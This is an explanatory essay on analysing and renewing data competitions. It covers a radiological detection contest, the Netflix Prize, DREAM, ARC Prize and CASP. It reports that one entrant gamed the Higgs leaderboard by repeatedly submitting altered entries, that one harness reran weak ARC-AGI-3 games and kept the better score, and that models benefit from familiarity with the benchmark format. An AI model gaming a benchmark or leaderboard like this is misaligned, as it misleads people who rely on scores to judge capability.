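AI agents make some of the starter material less important. A data scientist who knows nothing about radiation can ask one how cobalt-60 appears in detector data and have it write a program to read the files. This should bring in more people from other fields. But if most of them consult the same few models, they may all get the same advice, and the additional entrants would not bring new ideas.

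Whether this is happening in data competitions is still unclear, but a simple calculation shows how much it could lower the quality of the best entry. Suppose the quality of entries varies around an average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 100 independent entries will be about 25 points above the average. If the entries have so much in common that their quality has a correlation of 0.75, the best will be only about 12.5 points above the average, roughly the same as the best of six independent entries.

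A host can ask entrants which models they used and check whether entries built with the same model fail on the same cases. If they do, a prize for the entry that solves the most cases missed by all the others would give entrants a reason to try a different approach. Such an entry may rank well below the winner and still be worth combining with it.

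## Analysing the entries beyond the final ranking

Berkeley Lab won the 2018 radiological round by 1.3 points, but the government can't tell from that margin which program to put in a search vehicle. One program may find more plutonium while another raises fewer false alarms, and a single score adds the two together. It also averages over slow and fast detectors, and over unshielded and lead-shielded sources. After the deadline, the host no longer needs a single number. In a simulated competition, the host also knows the exact conditions of every run, so it can work out where each program succeeds and whether the test runs worked as intended.

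### Confusion tables and results by factor

Anderson-Cook and colleagues began with a confusion table for each team's best entry, with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the entry gave. The winner's table shows that the winning entry detected 74.7% of sources and correctly identified 93.2% of empty runs.

A larger table, with a row for each type of source, shows which sources a program confuses. The winner had most trouble with technetium-99m together with enriched uranium, which it often reported as uranium alone. A search team could probably tolerate that mistake, since the team would still know that uranium was present.

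The top 12 teams generally had more trouble detecting uranium and plutonium than iodine-131 and cobalt-60. They detected the mixture more often than any other source, but also misnamed it more often. Teams that detected one of the other sources could usually name it. Some lower-ranked teams beat the winner on particular sources.

The next step is to plot the runs by their conditions and mark each one as identified, misnamed or missed. The winner's misses for shielded plutonium came mainly in runs where the signal was weak compared with the background, and became somewhat more common as speed rose. The few runs where it found the plutonium but misnamed it were mostly slow ones with a weak signal. Presumably a slow pass collected enough gamma rays to reveal a source but too few to identify it.

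### A model of each entry's success

A plot can show only two or three factors at once. To separate the effects of all of them, Anderson-Cook and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each leading entry:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × signal-to-noise ratio + β₂ × shielding + β₃ × speed + β₄ × layout + β₅ × lane

Here p is the chance that the entry succeeds on a run, and shielding is 1 if the source is behind lead and 0 if it isn't. They fitted separate detection and identification models for each source. Each model started with extra terms for curved effects and for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. They removed the terms that made no significant difference and checked that the simpler model still fitted. For location, they used ordinary regression on how many seconds the entry missed by.

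| Factor | Detecting and naming a source | Locating it | Clearing an empty run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Strong effect | Strong effect | Does not apply |
| Shielding | Strong effect | Strong effect | Does not apply |
| Speed | Harder when fast | Larger errors when fast | Easier when fast |
| Traffic lane | Rarely significant | Moderate effect for some sources | Not in the model |
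| Street layout | Rarely significant | No clear effect reported | Almost never significant |

The lane may have mattered less than the experts expected because the signal-to-noise ratio already accounts for the source's position, and so included part of the effect of distance. A host could check this by refitting the model without the ratio.

The layout result is reassuring. Entrants had labelled examples from only half of the street layouts, so layout should have mattered if their programs had merely learned those streets. But all the layouts shared the same seven blocks, so the result is only mild evidence that the programs would work in a new city.

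Empty runs were easier at high speed, probably because a fast detector spends less time on the street and collects less data that could trigger a false alarm. If a program raises false alarms at a steady hourly rate, a run that lasts a tenth as long will have about a tenth as many, but driving faster won't reduce the number the team hears over a whole shift. A host who cares about the hourly rate should model that rather than false alarms per run.

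The runner-up, from Los Alamos, did better than the winner on empty runs at most speeds, but the two were similar above about 12 metres per second.

The models also show which parts of the problem are already solved. Both programs nearly always identified shielded plutonium when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 5 and the speed below 6 metres per second. When the signal was weakest and the detector was moving fastest, neither had more than a 20% chance of identifying it. A search team could use results like these to decide how slowly to drive.

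### Mapping the difference between two entries

To compare two entries, the host makes a grid of conditions, for example with speed on one axis and signal strength on the other. At each point, the host subtracts one model's predicted probability of success from the other's and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

A grid has many points, so Anderson-Cook and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, counting each point as one comparison. On a 20-by-20 grid, a difference must be 3.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 2.

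This is stricter than necessary, because tests at neighbouring points use the same two fitted models and are almost identical. Anderson-Cook and colleagues suggest a coarser grid or a less conservative correction. One could also resample the runs many times, refit both models each time, and record how far the largest difference on the map varies by chance.

For shielded plutonium, the winner's advantage was largest at low speed and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2. The runner-up seemed slightly better at high speed with a stronger signal, but that difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

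Differences on a map like this can reflect how cautious a program is rather than how well it detects sources. Los Alamos correctly reported no source in more of the empty runs and found less plutonium, which is what would happen if its program were just as good but had a higher alarm threshold. To find out, the host would have to compare both programs at the same false-alarm rate. That requires a confidence score for each run, and entrants had submitted only their final answers.

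### When two entries are equal in practice

A blank area on the difference map may mean that the two entries perform alike, or that the host has too few runs there to tell. The "probability of agreement" helps to distinguish these. The host first chooses a tolerance δ, the largest difference that would not matter in use. If the estimated difference at some point on the map is d, with standard error s, then

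probability of agreement = Φ((δ − d) / s) − Φ((−δ − d) / s)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The result is close to 1 only if the estimated difference is small and precise. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points:

| Estimated difference | Standard error | Statistically significant? | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 point | Yes | 0.98 |
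| 3 points | 5 points | No | 0.60 |
| 10 points | 2 points | Yes | 0.01 |

The first pair of entries differ, but not by enough to matter. The host needs more data to tell whether the second pair are equal.

The method comes from research on weapons. Stevens and Anderson-Cook (2017), in *Quantifying Similarity in Reliability Surfaces Using the Probability of Agreement*, asked whether the US Army's and Navy's stocks of one munition were similar enough in reliability to share a single model. Their experts chose a tolerance of 5 points and required a probability of agreement of at least 0.95. When the model used only the number of times a unit had been moved, this probability fell sharply between 90 and 150 moves, even though the Army's confidence interval lay entirely inside the Navy's. The Navy's interval was wide because hardly any of its units had been moved more than 100 times, so the overlap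 did not show that the two stocks were alike.

A probability of agreement of 0.95 means that if someone repeated the whole test, the measured difference would fall within the tolerance an estimated 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true difference is within the tolerance. In their formula for s, Stevens and Anderson-Cook add the two variances because the Army and Navy tested different units. In a competition both entries answer the same cases, so adding the variances will usually make s too large. Resampling whole runs and refitting both models avoids this.

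The answer also depends heavily on δ. In JMP's interview *The same, similar, or different?*, Stevens warns that someone could choose δ to get the result they want, so the host should set it before seeing the entries.

### Could the two best programs make a better one?

Anderson-Cook and colleagues hoped that hosts could combine the strengths of several entries into a "super-solution" that would dramatically outperform all of them. The top two teams in 2018 looked promising for this, since one consisted mainly of radiation experts and the other of five statisticians.

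Switching between the two teams' programs would help little with plutonium. The winner identified 57.8% of the plutonium runs, and 59.8% were identified by at least one of the two teams. Even a perfect switch, which always chose the right program, would therefore add only two percentage points. A real switch would have to choose using the data, and the difference map provides little information for that choice.

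The gain is small because the two programs failed on the same runs. Both failed on 40% of runs. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 20%, and a perfect switch would have identified about 80%.

These figures cover one source and two teams, so a combination might do better elsewhere, perhaps by using the runner-up's strength on empty runs. Programs can also be combined by adding their signals instead of switching between their final answers. Suppose two programs each measure a signal of 2.2 standard deviations but need 3 to raise an alarm, so both miss the source. If their errors are independent, adding the two signals gives 3.1 standard deviations, enough for an alarm. But both programs read the same gamma rays, so their errors will be similar. With a correlation of 0.8, the combined signal is only 2.3.

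### Contests where combining entries helped

Combining worked much better in a DREAM contest on breast cancer screening that ran in 2016 and 2017. Entrants' programs had to estimate the chance that a woman would receive a cancer diagnosis within a year of her mammogram. Afterwards the hosts invited the eight best teams to work together. They used a logistic regression to weight the eight programs' estimates, then made a second version that also included the radiologist's decision. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, compared how many cancer-free examinations each method cleared when it caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists:

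| | American data | Swedish data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Eight programs combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| One radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight programs and one radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% |

On the American data, combining the programs cut false alarms by 29%. The Swedish result is especially convincing because the hosts had trained the combination only on American patients. However, some of the gain came from better individual programs, because the teams kept improving them during the joint phase and one program overtook the contest's winner.

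In Sweden, two radiologists usually make a joint decision, and adding the programs to that decision brought no improvement. Schaffter and colleagues suggest this was because they had trained the combination on single radiologists' decisions. The radiologists also never saw the programs' output, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to it.

In an earlier DREAM contest, entrants had to work out which genes control which others. In *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012) averaged the ranks that 35 methods gave to each possible link. The combined list came first, third and sixth on the three networks, and had the best overall score by far, because no single method did well on all three. Combining different kinds of method worked better than combining similar ones. Including bad methods did little harm as long as they made up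 no more than about a fifth of the total.

*Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*, a later study of the same data, found less benefit from pooling. Pooling 38 methods gave a significantly worse result than the best single method, and pooling a chosen five to eight only matched it. But a researcher with a new network doesn't know which method will work best, so a combination that comes close every time may still be the safer choice.

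A host can easily estimate the possible gain from combining entries by counting the cases that at least one leading entry got right, as with the plutonium runs. If that number is barely above the winner's, only a method that combines the programs' confidences could help much. The host should also test any combination on cases that weren't used to build it, and consider the extra resources needed to run several programs instead of one.

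### Auditing the test cases

The entries also provide evidence about the competition's design. The host can count how many leading teams solved each test case and look for groups of cases that they all solved or all failed. Among the plutonium runs, for example, the slow ones with strong signals barely separated the top two teams.

For contests with several data sets, Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, recommend two measures:

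modelling difficulty = best entrant's score − baseline's score

intrinsic difficulty = highest possible score − best entrant's score

Suppose the baseline scores 60 out of 100 on two data sets, and the best entrant scores 90 on the first and 62 on the second. Modelling difficulty is the best entrant's gain over the baseline, which is 30 points on the first data set and only 2 on the second. Intrinsic difficulty is the gap between the best score and 100, which is 10 points on the first and 38 on the second. Marot and colleagues prefer data sets like the first, where good work raised the score well above the baseline.

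The names slightly overstate what the measures show. A data set may look intrinsically hard only because nobody tried the right method. A high modelling difficulty also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, since the leaders might all have scored 90.

The host can also recheck the labels of cases where strong entries consistently disagreed with the answer key. In the gene contest, Marbach and colleagues ran laboratory tests on 53 predicted links that nobody had observed before in the bacterium *E. coli*, and the results supported 23 of them. If the answer key had counted every unrecorded link as false, entrants would have been penalised for these discoveries. If a check like this turns up enough errors to change the winner, the host should publish the corrected ranking beside the official one.

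### Did the score choose the right entry?

The host can test the ranking by showing experts the leading entries' results by factor and their running costs, with names and ranks hidden, and asking which program they would use. If the experts don't pick the winner, the host should find out what the score left out.

Sometimes the score omits the computing power an entry needs. Marot and colleagues report that the second-placed entry in the TrackML accuracy contest, on particle paths, was highly original but needed too much computing power to be practical. In other cases, entrants may dispute how a measure is defined. The team that came second in the 2024 aerofoil contest calculated that its program was about 7,000 times faster than the conventional solver, but the official figure was 319. Yagoubi and colleagues explain that the hosts also timed the evaluation of the results, which machine learning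 doesn't speed up. That is reasonable if engineers also have to wait for such checks, but some entrants objected. The host can check how much such a dispute matters by rescoring the entries under the other definition.

The Netflix Prize is the best-known case of a host that did not use the winning entry. The company offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own, Cinematch. The score was the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual star ratings. According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, entrants had improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% within 18 months. Reaching 10% took about three years in all.

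Netflix used one earlier solution, with an improvement of 8.43%, on which a team had spent more than 2,000 hours. MathWorks reports that the company first had to adapt it to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million, with customers adding 4 million more every day. Netflix never adopted the solution that won the $1 million. It explained that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", as quoted in FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012). The company's priorities had also changed. In *Netflix Recommendations*, two of its engineers, Amatriain and Basilico (2012), describe how the task of recommending films evolved with the business.

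The score gave entrants no reason to care about engineering effort. Netflix could have limited running time, or required programs to keep up with a stream of new ratings, and might then have got a winning program it could use. No score could have accounted for the change in its business. Netflix still got a better program from the prize, but most of the useful improvement came well before the competition ended.

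### What to record

Most of this analysis is impossible if the host keeps only the final scores. Marot and colleagues list many of the records a host needs, and the analyses above call for a few more:

| Record | What the host can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every entry, with its time and its public and private scores | Trace how entrants improved and where they overfitted |
| The answer to each case, with a confidence | Compare entries at the same false-alarm rate, and combine them |
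| The factors behind each case, including those hidden from entrants | Fit models and draw difference maps |
| Code and running costs | Test programs on new data, and judge whether they are practical |
| A questionnaire about methods, time and computing power | Connect results with methods |
| A log of events and popular forum posts | Explain sudden jumps on the leaderboard |

The host has to ask for code in the rules, because entrants with no chance of a prize rarely hand it over afterwards. Marot and colleagues advise announcing a questionnaire in the last few days of the competition, before people move on, and encouraging low-ranked entrants to answer it too. A low-ranked entry may still contain a good idea.

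Informal sources such as blogs can help hosts learn how entrants got their scores. In the Higgs boson challenge, the entrant who led the public leaderboard had set up a program that submitted five slightly altered entries a day until one got a lucky score. The hosts learned this from the entrant's blog, which they found through a web search.

All this takes time, and the organisers are usually tired of the competition by then. Marot and colleagues recommend that grant-funded hosts plan for at least a year of work after the deadline.

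## Keeping a repeated competition able to separate entries

Many hosts repeat a competition, partly to see whether entrants improve. A test set that separated entries well the first time may stop doing so, and the right fix depends on the cause.

Cases of middling difficulty become easy as entrants improve, which is welcome. But cases also become less useful when they are reused, because every reported score reveals a little about the answers, entrants publish their solutions, and copies of the cases end up in the text used to train AI models. Once people know what kind of case to expect, they also build programs that handle that kind and little else.

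### Signs that a test is losing its value

The easiest sign to spot is a row of nearly equal scores at the top. ARC Prize, a foundation that holds contests on visual puzzles, also tries its puzzles on commercial AI models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models have exactly the same score, 98.5%, on the oldest set, ARC-AGI-1. The newer ARC-AGI-2 still separates some of them:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
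|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 60.4% |

The first and last of these models are 4 points apart on the old set and 35 points apart on the new one.

Even ARC-AGI-2 has almost no room left for higher scores. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% on 120 puzzles means it missed about five. If a later model got all 120 right, the two would differ on only those five puzzles. With two equally good models that differ on five puzzles, one would get all five right and the other none 6% of the time, so even a perfect score would not be significantly better than GPT-6.2's at the usual 5% level. On any test that marks each answer right or wrong, no later entry can show a significant lead once the leader misses fewer than six cases.

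Another sign is a growing number of cases that every leading entry gets right. Cases that they all miss can also keep scores tied. The ten models that scored exactly 98.5% probably failed on the same one or two puzzles, which may have wrong official answers.

None of these signs can distinguish better entrants from worn-out cases. For that, the host needs fresh cases, ideally a reserve set aside before the first edition and never scored. The host also needs an old program that nobody could have tuned to the test. Suppose the results are:

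| | Old cases | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Program from before the first edition | 60% | 58% |
| This year's winner | 90% | 75% |

The old program did about equally well on both sets, so the reserve is only slightly harder. The winner's 15-point drop must come mostly from familiarity with the old cases, and the real improvement is about 17 points instead of 30. A reserve won't reveal specialisation, though, because a specialised program does well on any case of the familiar kind. To detect specialisation, the host needs some cases that other people made in a different way.

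### The ARC Prize from 2024 to 2026

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on problems the solver has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, an entry makes two attempts and earns the mark only if one of them is exactly right.

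In the first contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* cites a later analysis that found 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one entry. Many entries tried huge numbers of grid operations until something fitted, so much of the test probably didn't need the reasoning that Chollet wanted to measure.

Later contests used the same 100 private puzzles, and by 2024 the hosts had reported about 10,000 scores on them. That year 1,430 teams took part, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). Some of the rise could have come from tuning entries to those puzzles. But scores rose at a similar rate on a second leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing power.

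The designers of ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the old set in 2025, left out puzzles that a brute-force search could solve and tested the new ones on members of the public. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them. The designers then used these results to make the test sets equally hard. *Navigating ARC-AGI* lists three test sets of 120 puzzles each: a public one on which entrants can test a finished program themselves, a "semi-private" one for the leaderboard and a private one that decides the winners.

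Matching the sets in difficulty makes a gap between an entry's scores on them easier to interpret. If an entry does worse on the private set, overfitting is the most likely cause, because the puzzles there are unlikely to be harder. However, the match depends on the quality of the human results, and programs may struggle with puzzles that people find easy.

The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on the private set. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the hosts' 85% target, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

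Repeated use of the same test puzzles can't explain much of that rise, because the private puzzles had decided only one earlier contest and teams saw their private scores only at the end. Commercial models also passed 90% on the semi-private set during 2026. Specialisation is harder to rule out. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that models can do well partly through knowledge of the format. In one test, a Google model's written reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although its instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning private score. The 2026 results are strong evidence that programs can now solve new puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence that they can solve other kinds.

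A fixed target also needs enough test cases. On 120 puzzles, a program that would solve 82% in the long run has almost a one in four chance of reaching 85%. Chen's score was comfortably above the target, but a team that only just reached it may have been lucky.

### A test that went from too hard to too easy

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. At each step, an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent must experiment to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning.

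The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline, and a partial score if it finishes but takes more. The baseline is demanding, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model scored 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for one leading model and 0.18% for another, a difference too small to show much about either. The hosts learned more by reading 160 replays of the games. By September one model had scored 99.9%, so the test's scores could separate the strongest commercial models well for only a few months.

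The test was still useful for separating entrants in the prize competition, whose programs had to run offline. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

The ceiling exists partly because the score gives no credit for beating the human baseline. The hosts also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Counts like that can still distinguish models after all of them have reached 100%.

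### The model or the software around it

An AI model needs software called a harness to play these games. The harness passes the model each new screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize used one plain harness for every model so that the comparison would be fair.

In July OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, as its own products ordinarily do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and that the model wrote a sixth as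 much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and the official results list Opus 5's score alongside the 7.8%.

Better software can do far more than restore a model's memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games without changing the models. They also used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which ordinary entries can't do.

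The Decoder reports that Chollet responded by barring harnesses built for the benchmark and accepting general settings that any customer can use, as long as the company's settings and costs are public. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make the comparison less equal.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the hosts ran it both ways and published both results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Later models had similar gaps:

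| Model | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness can also change the winner. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, but in the official results it scored 97.7%, presumably with Anthropic's settings, and finished behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100%.

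Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Constantin also warns against a widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, so a better model accounts for at least as much of the improvement as better software.

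In an ordinary data competition, entrants write all the software and the ranking compares complete programs, so the host rarely needs to separate the effect of a model from that of its harness, the software that runs it. The distinction matters when the host puts bare models on the leaderboard or uses one as a baseline. A host who wants to know which model is better should use the same harness for all of them, and one who wants to know what a buyer would get should allow each company's normal settings. In both cases, the host has to keep at least one harness unchanged from year to year. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether higher scores come from better models or better software.

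### CASP gets new cases every round

CASP, the protein-structure contest, has largely avoided worn-out cases. For each round, laboratories supply the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured but not yet published, or are about to measure. CASP's hosts can therefore use research already under way, whereas ARC's designers have to invent every new puzzle.

Entrants solved CASP's main task even though the cases were fresh. CASP's usual score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of a predicted protein lies close to its measured position. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. At a score of about 90, the remaining errors are roughly as large as the uncertainty in the measurements, so the score could hardly have separated a better program from AlphaFold 2.

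For 2022, the hosts kept the format but dropped some older tasks, such as improving a rough prediction, and added RNA molecules, proteins bound to small drug-like molecules, and proteins that take more than one shape. In the 2024 round, leading programs got the overall shape of nearly all single proteins right, but RNA remained difficult unless a similar structure was already known.

New cases make it harder to compare years, because one round's proteins may be easier than the last round's. CASP's assessors therefore grade each protein by how closely it resembles known structures, and compare results on proteins with similar grades. Standard versions of AlphaFold also take part as reference entries. ARC's hosts could compare 24.03% with 91.25% directly because both scores came from the same set.

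### Choosing the next edition

| Choice | When it suits | Comparison with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases of the same kind | The leaders are near the top, but harder cases still matter in use | Possible if the host reruns old programs on the new cases |
| New factors | Programs do well on the old conditions but face others in the field | Direct only for the conditions that both editions share |
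| A new task | Entrants have solved the old problem | Only through systems that can attempt both tasks |
| Retirement | Further gains would be of no use to the host | The old results stand, but nobody adds to them |

RADAI, the successor to the radiological street data, combines the first two approaches. Its designers added new street conditions and used existing programs to set the strength of the sources. Scores on RADAI can't be compared with those from 2019, but the 2019 hosts required working copies of the ten leading programs, and anyone who still has them could adapt them to the new data.

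Running an old program on the new test gives a rough way to convert scores between editions. Suppose last year's winner scored 90% on the old test and gets 55% on the new one. On the logit scale used earlier for difficulty, those scores are 2.2 and 0.2, so the new test is about 2 units harder. If this year's winner scores 70% on the new test, or 0.85 units, it would have scored about 2.85 units on the old one, or roughly 94.5%.

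This assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that the old program was not overfitted to the old test. If it was, the new test will seem harder than it is and this year's winner will get too much credit. Using several old programs links the tests more reliably than using one. The host can also reuse some unpublished old cases in the new test, although each reuse makes them slightly less reliable.

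For a new task such as ARC-AGI-3, there is usually no sensible way to convert scores between editions. A host who wants a continuous record can run both editions side by side for a year. ARC Prize did this in 2026, with separate contests on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Before the start, it announced that ARC-AGI-2 would not return to the competition, so entrants knew where to put their effort. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

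Retired cases can still serve as a minimum standard, since a program that fails on them is unlikely to be ready for harder ones. If the host publishes the answers, others can check them and learn from the mistakes, but the host should first set aside any cases needed to link future editions.
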